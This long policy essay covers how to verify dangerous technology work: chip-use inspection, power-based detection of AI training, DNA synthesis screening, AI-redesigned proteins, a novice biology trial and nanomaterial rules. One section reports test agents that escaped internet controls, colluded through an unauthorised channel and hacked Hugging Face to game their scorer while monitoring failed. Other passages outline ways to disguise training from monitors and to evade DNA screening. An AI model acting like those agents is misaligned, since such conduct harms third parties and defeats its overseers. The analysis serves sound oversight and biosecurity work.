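Someone with a copy of a model's weights may not need AI chips to run it. Shavit warns that consumer graphics cards can run a model, because running one needs much less communication between chips than training does. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can have the model that day without buying more chips.

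They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. Shavit accepts that small-scale training can do serious harm, giving the example of vision models for terrorists' drones. But checking for it in hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable. The 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* also sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

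Even without the weights, a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. It sends the large model many questions, collects the answers and trains the small model to reproduce them. The small model benefits from computing that somebody else has already paid for. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose that a published model with 8 billion weights learns from a billion tokens of answers, both invented figures. The training then takes

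6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which eight H100s could perform in a little over four hours at 40 per cent use. That is about a two-hundredth of the 10²² operations above which the MIRI draft requires approval.

The small model will usually be weaker than the large one and may learn only the skills that the questions covered. That could be enough if the danger depends on one particular skill. The company running the large model might notice a suspicious pattern of questions, but someone monitoring its chips couldn't tell this customer from any other.

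### More capability from the same model

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. With longer reasoning, the model works through more intermediate steps, or makes more attempts, before giving its answer, and its weights stay the same.

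Suppose a model finds a certain kind of software flaw in 1 per cent of its attempts, and a program can check each result. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are only partly independent, because a model that lacks the right idea may fail the same way each time. Still, the model's owner could get much better results on some tasks by making more attempts, without buying chips or training anything. A chip count would show how many attempts the owner could make, but not whether it was making them.

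### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of cybersecurity problems. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products so that it could measure their full ability. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

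*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

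All of this started on computing capacity that OpenAI was entitled to use. A perfect record of chip production would have shown that OpenAI was among the few companies able to train such models, which everyone knew, and would have given no warning of the attack. Knowing the model's size would not have helped much either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI's first account of the incident (2026) described it as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

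The later account attributes much of the attack to post-training and long reasoning. Reinforcement learning had encouraged similar kinds of cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely. The agents that drove the attack also reasoned at extreme length, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. They rarely gave up, even though the 898 test problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including some with published weights, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

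OpenAI's software monitoring did badly too. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were responsible. It had failed to act on warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But METR and Redwood were eventually able to work out what had happened from software records, by reading about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

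### Shavit's proposal for inspecting chips

Chip-use verification tries to establish what known chips have been computing. Much of the work on it goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper, which proposes four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly freezes it, copies the model weights in its memory and records a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at various stages.
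3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer provides the matching transcript, and the two sides re-run parts of the training to check that it would have produced those weights.

The scheme relies on a model's training data and settings almost exactly determining its weights. Shavit thinks it plausible, though unproven, that a developer could not invent an innocent training transcript that leads to the same weights. A genuine transcript would reveal much more than a chip count: how much computing the run used, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how the finished model scores on tests.

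Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. If an illegal run uses a share *q* of an owner's chips, and each of those chips has a chance *w* of holding a relevant snapshot, then *s* inspections succeed with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q* × *w*)ˢ.

Suppose the run occupies 4,030 of an owner's 100,000 chips for a year, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. A chip then has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. A single inspection would succeed only 3.8 per cent of the time, but 60 spread over the year would have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Shavit's figures show how quickly the work grows for smaller runs:

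| Operations in the run | H100s needed for a year at full speed | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That seems feasible, since the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, but enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would require far more.

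Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the security features the proposal needs. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat the protections on a chip, so inspectors would have to rely on finding the damage afterwards. A chip's built-in software also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves this.

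### Re-running work and recording traffic

By 2026 engineers were working on pilots and testbeds. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that records network traffic and re-runs some of the work. It also says that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is operating a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. These are the firms' own descriptions. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to prove which weights produced them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Ansari found no prototype of a more ambitious idea, in which several parties would have to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start.

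Re-running everything would double the amount of computing, so most designs check samples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for customers who pay a company to fine-tune or run a private model. The company divides the model into blocks of layers and gives the customer hashes of the data that pass between them. The customer can later choose a small part of the calculation, and a protected area of a processor repeats it and compares the results. This can show that the company did a declared job correctly, but not that it ran no other jobs.

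In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that inspectors could look for undeclared work. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes, and the owner would have to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The device would also change features of each message, such as its timing, that someone could use to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

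The device is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the run itself. It works only if guards make sure that no other cable, radio or storage device carries the results out. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* defends this sort of compromise, arguing that evasion only has to be very likely to be caught or too small to matter. The device could have recorded hashes of the agents' traffic during the Hugging Face attack, but a hash is unreadable by itself, and nobody would have known which ones to ask about until the damage was done.

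Inspectors could also restrict the chips instead of recording them. Large-scale training needs fast connections between many chips, so inspectors could let chips communicate freely within small groups but limit the links between groups. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found in experiments that such limits separate training from inference, but they would not restrict the longer reasoning in the Hugging Face case.

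### Recognising training by its power use

An inspector could also clamp a sensor around a power cable, which doesn't require trusting the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their program used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work, with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on new models. It could identify training mainly by the step that updates the weights, which never happens in inference and usually draws less power.

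The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The most successful mixed small weight updates into long stretches of inference. A detector trained on the other three disguises caught this one only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, although adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which the experiment did not include, similarly mixes long inference with occasional updates, so ordinary post-training may be hard to detect even when nobody is hiding it.

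Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave the detector a different job. It learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. Over a day of testing on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips had the same rate, inspectors would get over 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a real training run would trigger thousands of chips together and for much longer. (One alarm is also too few to give a reliable rate.)

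This method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training. An owner who secretly trained for 90 seconds during a half-hour recording could therefore do that kind of training later without raising an alarm. The detector still recognised undisguised training, so testing it with a known example would not have exposed the trick.

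Meters for whole buildings would be easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Their best disguise, which varied the amount of work between exchanges, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, disguised training needed about two to four times as much computing for the same result.

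Those detection rates come from simulated power data, since the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. The meter detects a rhythm in power use that some other machines share. It can't show what a model is learning, and it can't detect when a model is only reasoning for longer, because that doesn't produce the training rhythm.

### Secrets and trust return

Verifying how chips are used has to expose some of what software audits expose. To re-run part of a training run, a computer needs the model's weights, data and code, which companies and armies most want to protect. Even a sensor on a power cable may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models, and others in which attackers reconstructed users' text. A meter that took readings less often would presumably leak less, and their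 detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 readings.

Each side also has to trust the equipment. An owner may fear that the inspectors' computer will be used to steal its model, while inspectors may fear that the owner's computer will give false results. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that each side re-run the work on its own computers, with controls on what either side's computers can send out, and that the two sides compare the answers. The traffic recorder relies on a similar idea. The owner gets a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only hashes. Baker and colleagues see plausible ways to overcome each obstacle they identified, but they don't consider the technical checks ready yet.

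These checks are narrower than a full audit. They establish whether certain chips ran certain programs, which a computer can often confirm without showing anyone the contents. They also make it harder to keep a model out of an audit, because the owner would have to account for the time of every monitored chip. But someone still has to test whether the declared model is dangerous, and the model may recognise the test. Baker and colleagues add that a model can verifiably stay below a limit on computing or a test score and still be unsafe, because the limit may be badly chosen.

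The guarantee also covers only the chips that an owner lets inspectors monitor. Shavit suggests starting with some chips exempt and pressing owners to include more over time. Governments would probably resist including their military chips the longest, and inspectors would have little more than the count for those.

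## Screening DNA orders and synthesis machines

A DNA order reveals more about how the product will be used than a chip count does, and most laboratories that need DNA have to order it. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) reports that central suppliers do almost all DNA synthesis, although machines that make short pieces in the user's own laboratory have been on sale since the 1980s.

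### Why the checkpoint is the order

A small biology laboratory uses about as much power as other small businesses, and its refrigerators and incubators could belong to a clinic or a brewery. An unlicensed laboratory came to light in Las Vegas in 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, which discusses such laboratories in general, complains that they have operated in the United States until somebody found them by accident. They had no equivalent of the cooling tower or the 10-megawatt power line to lead a searcher to them.

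Most of a laboratory's purchases, like its building, reveal little about its work. Iraq's imports of growth medium exposed its biological weapons programme because they amounted to tens of tonnes, but a small group needs very little, and hobbyists already make their own substitutes. Gene-length DNA has no homemade substitute, because making it with few errors takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control. IFP also argues that almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA. If a government restricted a more specialised input instead, an attacker could switch to a pathogen that didn't require it.

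Some work on pathogens doesn't require synthetic DNA. IFP considers live pathogens about as important a checkpoint as DNA synthesis, since someone who already has a pathogen doesn't have to build its genome. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on new American rules, that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. So DNA screening would have exposed a secret laboratory only if it had ordered synthetic DNA. One that worked with samples from patients, animals or another laboratory would not appear in a DNA company's records.

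### Screening step by step

Companies differ in the details, but a full check goes roughly like this:

1. **Customer check.** The company establishes who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the DNA. Staff may look at the customer's employer and publications, and compare the name with sanctions lists.
2. **Sequence comparison.** Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and flags close matches.
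3. **Expert review.** A biologist looks at each flagged order. Dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with their relatives, so a match may mean nothing. If the match is real, the reviewer asks what the customer intends to do, since vaccine developers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses.
4. **Decision.** The company fills the order, holds it until it has more information, or refuses it. It may also report the customer to the authorities.
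5. **Record keeping.** The company stores the order and the result, so that investigators can trace the DNA later.

Computers do the second step cheaply. Free tools can screen thousands of letters per second, and IFP says no supplier in 2026 can credibly claim that comparing sequences is too expensive. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 20 per cent to the price of a $70 order and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent. Someone who orders from three companies now goes through three checks. The cost would fall further if researchers could prove their identity once and use the same credential with every supplier.

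Suppliers also disagree about what is dangerous. According to IFP, about 1,400 microbes are known to make people ill, but few could seriously damage a country's health, farming or security. No government had published a sufficiently detailed list of dangerous sequences when IFP wrote its guide in June 2026, so companies used different databases. A consortium of suppliers, software makers and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and hopes regulators will adopt its work.

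### Illustration: a million orders

Suppose suppliers receive a million orders in a year, ten of them from people who intend harm. The software flags 90 per cent of the harmful orders and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but with them the software would flag nine harmful orders, miss one, and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

In general, if a share *p* of orders is harmful, and the software flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the chance that a flagged order is harmful is

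*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

which here is about 0.9 per cent. A reviewer who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 99 times in 100, which is a dangerous habit to learn.

If reviewers wrongly clear one of the nine flagged harmful orders and wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the flagged harmless ones, the company ships two of the ten harmful orders and turns away about 20 honest customers. If the company made the software more sensitive, so that it flagged 99 per cent of harmful orders but also 1 per cent of harmless ones, it would catch about one more harmful order a year, and reviewers would have 10,000 false alarms to check instead of 1,000.

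Real attempts may be rarer than ten in a million. In Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience says that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Suppliers therefore have almost no real cases from which to learn how well their screening works, so they have to rely on test orders.

### How many suppliers have to screen?

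Supporters of screening disagree about how much harm a few careless suppliers can do. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single badly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP rejects this view and aims to have 80 per cent of suppliers screening by 2030, with 90 per cent of those able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

IFP's argument depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen orders. IFP compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, but thieves couldn't tell which, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack. An attacker who can't tell which DNA companies screen runs a similar risk with every order.

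A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose a buyer picks suppliers at random, a share *c* of them screen, and screening catches a share *e* of dangerous orders. Each refusal has a chance *r* of ending the attempt, because the police intervene or the buyer gives up. Otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance that the buyer eventually gets the DNA is

(1 − *c* × *e*) / (1 − *c* × *e* × (1 − *r*)).

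With *e* at 90 per cent, this gives:

| Suppliers that screen | A refusal never ends the attempt | Half of refusals end it | Every refusal ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |

If nothing happens after a refusal, the buyer can keep trying until an order gets through, however many companies screen, so reporting matters as much as refusing. In the middle column, each additional supplier that screens helps more than the one before. The same pattern is stronger in a more detailed model commissioned by IFP, which includes people who are deterred from ordering at all. In that model, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage hardly helps, while the benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60 per cent.

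If the buyer knows which companies don't screen, however, the chance of success is close to 100 per cent in every cell. ChinaTalk's warning is right in that case, and IFP accepts this by making secrecy one of its targets. For the same reason, IFP opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen, although such lists would reward responsible companies. I find its argument persuasive for an impulsive or poorly informed attacker. A patient one might identify the companies that don't screen by placing harmless orders and seeing which companies ask questions, and a government with its own laboratories may not need to order anything.

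### Dangerous proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software mostly looks for similarity to known threats. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and AI protein-design tools can produce a similar shape from a rather different sequence. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft tested whether proteins redesigned this way could get past the software, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as part of *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

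The researchers used openly available design tools to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people. They then ran the DNA sequences for these proteins through four screening tools that suppliers use. The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form. On the redesigned versions, according to Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, two tools did well, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through. Science's news story, reposted by Event Frontier, gives one tool's miss rate as more than 75 per cent.

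The team kept this secret while the software makers worked on repairs. The makers updated three of the four tools, mainly to catch the variants most likely to still work. After the repairs, the tools missed only about 3 per cent of variants. All four tools were more likely to flag a variant the closer its predicted structure was to the original. This is reassuring because a variant that folds into a different shape will probably not work.

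The experiment took place on computers and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants, caught or missed, would have been dangerous. A later laboratory study made redesigned versions of harmless proteins and found that they did not reliably keep their function. This suggests that the tools of the time could not easily produce a protein that both worked and escaped the repaired software, though results from a few harmless proteins may not hold for toxins.

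*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test, which checked whether the repaired software could still recognise 5,505 of the redesigned proteins from pieces of their genes. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes. Of the others, one missed many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers concluded that repaired software works against the design tools now in wide use. They have not published the sequences, and anyone who wants the data has to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva.

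They don't expect this to last. If design tools become able to make working proteins with very little similarity to anything natural, software that looks for similarity will fail. A list of known threats also has no entry for a protein that nobody has made before, whether a new toxin or a part for a nanoscale machine. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a protein would do instead of which known protein it resembles. It argues that working proteins are subject to physical and chemical constraints that software can learn, and recommends starting with toxins as the easiest case. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no screening tool of this kind was ready for use in 2026.

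The first working genomes written entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria, appeared in September 2025. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-designed pathogens, says that current screening software would recognise these genomes because they still closely resemble natural ones.

Schneier is pessimistic about this arms race. IFP also expects it to become harder to win, but thinks it is less urgent for now, since an attacker doesn't need clever redesigns as long as some suppliers don't screen at all. Those priorities seem right for a government with limited money. One research collaboration repaired four widely used tools, but getting hundreds of companies to use them has taken almost two decades and isn't finished.

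### A trial with 153 beginners

Screening matters more if AI gives many more people the skill to use what they order. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public experiment of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

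Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped people finish. But with only nine successes in all, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With success this rare,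 they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell growing, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

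Knowing why AI helped so little makes it easier to predict what newer models will do. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. A better text model would do little to change that. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and an analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that they frequently gave incorrect advice. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes.

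The participants used the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety filters for dangerous topics switched off. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and by late 2026 the systems they tested were more than a year old. In IFP's guide, staff of Sentinel Bio bet that this will be the last trial of its kind to find no substantial effect. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial and also funds work on DNA screening, so it has an interest in the question, but the bet is reasonable. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with 2026 models that would settle it.

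The trial also left out obtaining DNA, the step that screening controls. The researchers supplied the DNA and other materials, and participants never had to get an order past a supplier or set up a laboratory. Even if a later trial finds that AI has made the bench work much easier, beginners will still need to obtain the DNA.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Most of the commonly cited rules are guidance, proposals or funding conditions. None of the four jurisdictions below is known to require every supplier on its market to screen.

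| | Binding duties | Guidance, proposals and voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, with full effect from October 2027 | Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover all suppliers |
| European Union | No general screening duty in force as of June 2026 | The proposed Biotech Act would introduce one |
| United Kingdom | No general screening duty in force as of June 2026 | Screening guidance; the government has named mandatory screening a priority |
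| China | No specific screening mandate in IFP's survey | Leading companies screen voluntarily |

The American policy dates from 5 November 2026. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers already had to buy from companies that screen, but companies could certify themselves, and later tests found that some screened badly. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the changes. Certified suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers. The software will send its own reports to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a company cannot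 simply ignore a flagged order.

The penalties fall mainly on recipients of federal funding. An institution can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to police their own staff. 王 quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects this to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers.

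The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes they will. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a malicious buyer could most easily pass for one of those customers. Esvelt also notes that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers so that none sees all of it. Work has begun on a clearinghouse where suppliers could compare orders, but it would depend on competitors sharing information about their customers.

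The policy also conflicts with IFP's advice about secrecy. Researchers can't obey the rule unless they can find out which companies are certified, but anyone trying to evade screening could use the same information to avoid those companies. A law that covered every supplier would remove this problem.

Two bills in Congress would move toward mandatory screening. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers. The House has its own bipartisan bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Major American suppliers also support a law, since it would bind their cheaper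 competitors. Until one passes, a future administration can rewrite the policy, and NIST has to carry it out with whatever money it gets. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the money is assured.

In Europe, the Biotech Act is mostly about loosening regulation, but DNA screening is one of its few new security requirements. According to IFP, British analysts estimate that each £1 spent on compulsory screening in the UK would save £3.50 by preventing pandemics, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. This estimate is no more certain than its guess about how often someone would try to start a pandemic.

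Among the countries without a mandate, China matters most because it has the most suppliers. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates risky biotechnology in general. ChinaTalk proposes adding DNA screening to the agenda of the US–China talks on AI, arguing that it would cost AI developers almost nothing and be fairly easy to verify. My own suggestion is that either side could verify it by placing test orders with the other's companies. It is hard to think of a chip agreement that outsiders could check this way. No comparable test exists for state laboratories, where the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

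American rules may have some effect abroad even without an agreement. Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that access to the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted better software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Foreign companies that sell only in their own countries will not have this incentive.

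### Synthesizers on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA where the user works, so no supplier sees the order. The machines are about the size of a small refrigerator. When IFP studied them in December 2024, they could make only short pieces of DNA and could not replace a commercial supplier for someone who needed a whole genome. The most advanced model on sale cost $292,000.

IFP asked professional forecasters when a machine would be able to make a long gene. Their median date was September 2028, with a middle range from August 2027 to May 2030. They expected the cheapest such machine to cost about $190,000 in 2030 and forecast worldwide sales of only 54, with a middle range of 11 to 172. Central suppliers already sell DNA at or near cost, so many laboratories would have little reason to buy their own machine.

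If the forecasts are even roughly right, governments could keep a register of every advanced synthesizer in the world on one sheet of paper. That is far easier than tracking 20 million AI chips, and it will be easiest before the machines become common. Each machine also needs a regular supply of chemicals, some of which only its maker sells, so the maker stays in contact with the owner long after the sale. Yet IFP wrote in 2026 that nobody was working full-time on securing these machines.

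A register would show who has a machine but not what they make with it. For that, the machine has to screen each job before it starts. It could check jobs against a stored list of dangerous sequences, but the list would go out of date. An offline machine can also refuse a job, but it can't report an owner who keeps trying or detect that two machines are making parts of the same thing. Screening on a central server solves these problems, but some laboratories don't want to connect their equipment to the internet or reveal their designs to anyone.

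SecureDNA, a free screening system, has tried to satisfy both sides. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes its method, which uses cryptography to compare sequences without revealing them. For a machine that must stay offline, IFP describes the following procedure:

1. The user sends the sequence to the screening server from an ordinary computer.
2. If the sequence passes, the server issues a digital certificate that permits that sequence and no other.
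3. The user carries the certificate to the machine on a small hardware token.
4. The machine checks the certificate and makes the DNA.

This resembles proposals for chips that need permission to run, except that the approval is for a readable sequence rather than a computation whose purpose is unclear. It shares the weakness that the machine's owner can take their time trying to tamper with it. But an attacker who can defeat well-designed protections probably has more options than most, and the controls would still stop people with less technical skill.

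The November 2026 policy requires built-in screening on machines that federally funded laboratories buy. These machines must refuse any job that verified software has not approved, and may work offline only under conditions that NIST has checked. Gronvall points out that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones but doesn't oblige them to, so many will stay in use without controls. Export rules, including those of the Australia Group, cover the more capable machines but don't affect sales within a country. IFP also doubts that governments enforce these rules consistently.

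### Laboratories for hire

A customer can also avoid handling DNA. Contract research organisations carry out experiments for a fee, and cloud laboratories let customers run robotic equipment over the internet. Both could give someone without training access to the practical skills that were in short supply in Hong and colleagues' trial. IFP expects both to become natural checkpoints as their microbiology services grow.

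Laboratories that run experiments for outside customers resemble the cloud companies that rent out AI chips, in that the owner of the equipment may be respectable and the customer unknown. But because a laboratory handles the materials and has to know the steps of the experiment, its staff can see more of a customer's purpose than a cloud company can, or than a DNA supplier can from a sequence alone. A customer could still divide the work among several laboratories, or describe a dangerous project as an ordinary one.

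The proposed remedy is for these laboratories to check customers much as DNA suppliers do. The single credential that would spare researchers repeated checks could cover these laboratories too, and Sentinel Bio is already supporting a version that would work across DNA suppliers and AI platforms. An AI company could require the credential before answering advanced questions about virology, and a laboratory could require it before accepting the experiment. If they also told each other whom they had refused, someone turned away by one would find it harder to try another, but they would have to keep records on many innocent scientists.

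The American policy covers purchases of DNA and synthesizers, and apparently places no general duty on contract laboratories to check who their customers are. Far fewer people have studied checks at these laboratories than DNA screening, and no one has published a test of how many laboratories would accept a suspicious job.

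## Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing

Nanotechnology refers to both an existing industry and a proposed one. The existing industry makes nanomaterials, substances with at least one dimension of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Substances may become stronger or more reactive at this size. Ordinary chemical plants make nanomaterials for products such as sunscreen and tyres. The proposed industry, molecular manufacturing, would use programmable machines to build objects molecule by molecule. Nobody has built such a machine, but one appears in a well-known warning about AI.

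### What nanomaterial producers report

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects information on nanomaterials under a Toxic Substances Control Act rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), which took effect in August 2017. The rule applies to a solid with particles of 1 to 100 nanometres if the small size gives the substance new properties and the company makes it that small to get them. The company must report the substance's identity, production volume, manufacturing methods and uses, how people or the environment might be exposed to it, and any existing safety data. The company reports once for each form of the substance, normally at least 135 days before production starts.

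The EPA counts a change in the manufacturing process as creating a new form only if the average particle size and at least one of four other properties, such as surface area, shift by more than seven standard deviations. For example, if the surface area was 50 square metres per gram with a standard deviation of 5, it would have to rise above 85 or fall below 15. The EPA chose the four properties because they affect health and safety. It left out others, such as the colour of light a particle emits, that may matter more to what the material can do.

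The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year. Since 2020, companies have also had to describe any nanoscale forms in the registration. France's R-Nano register has a threshold of 100 grams a year. Companies report to it annually and must name the professional users they supply, which makes it closer to a tracking system than REACH is.

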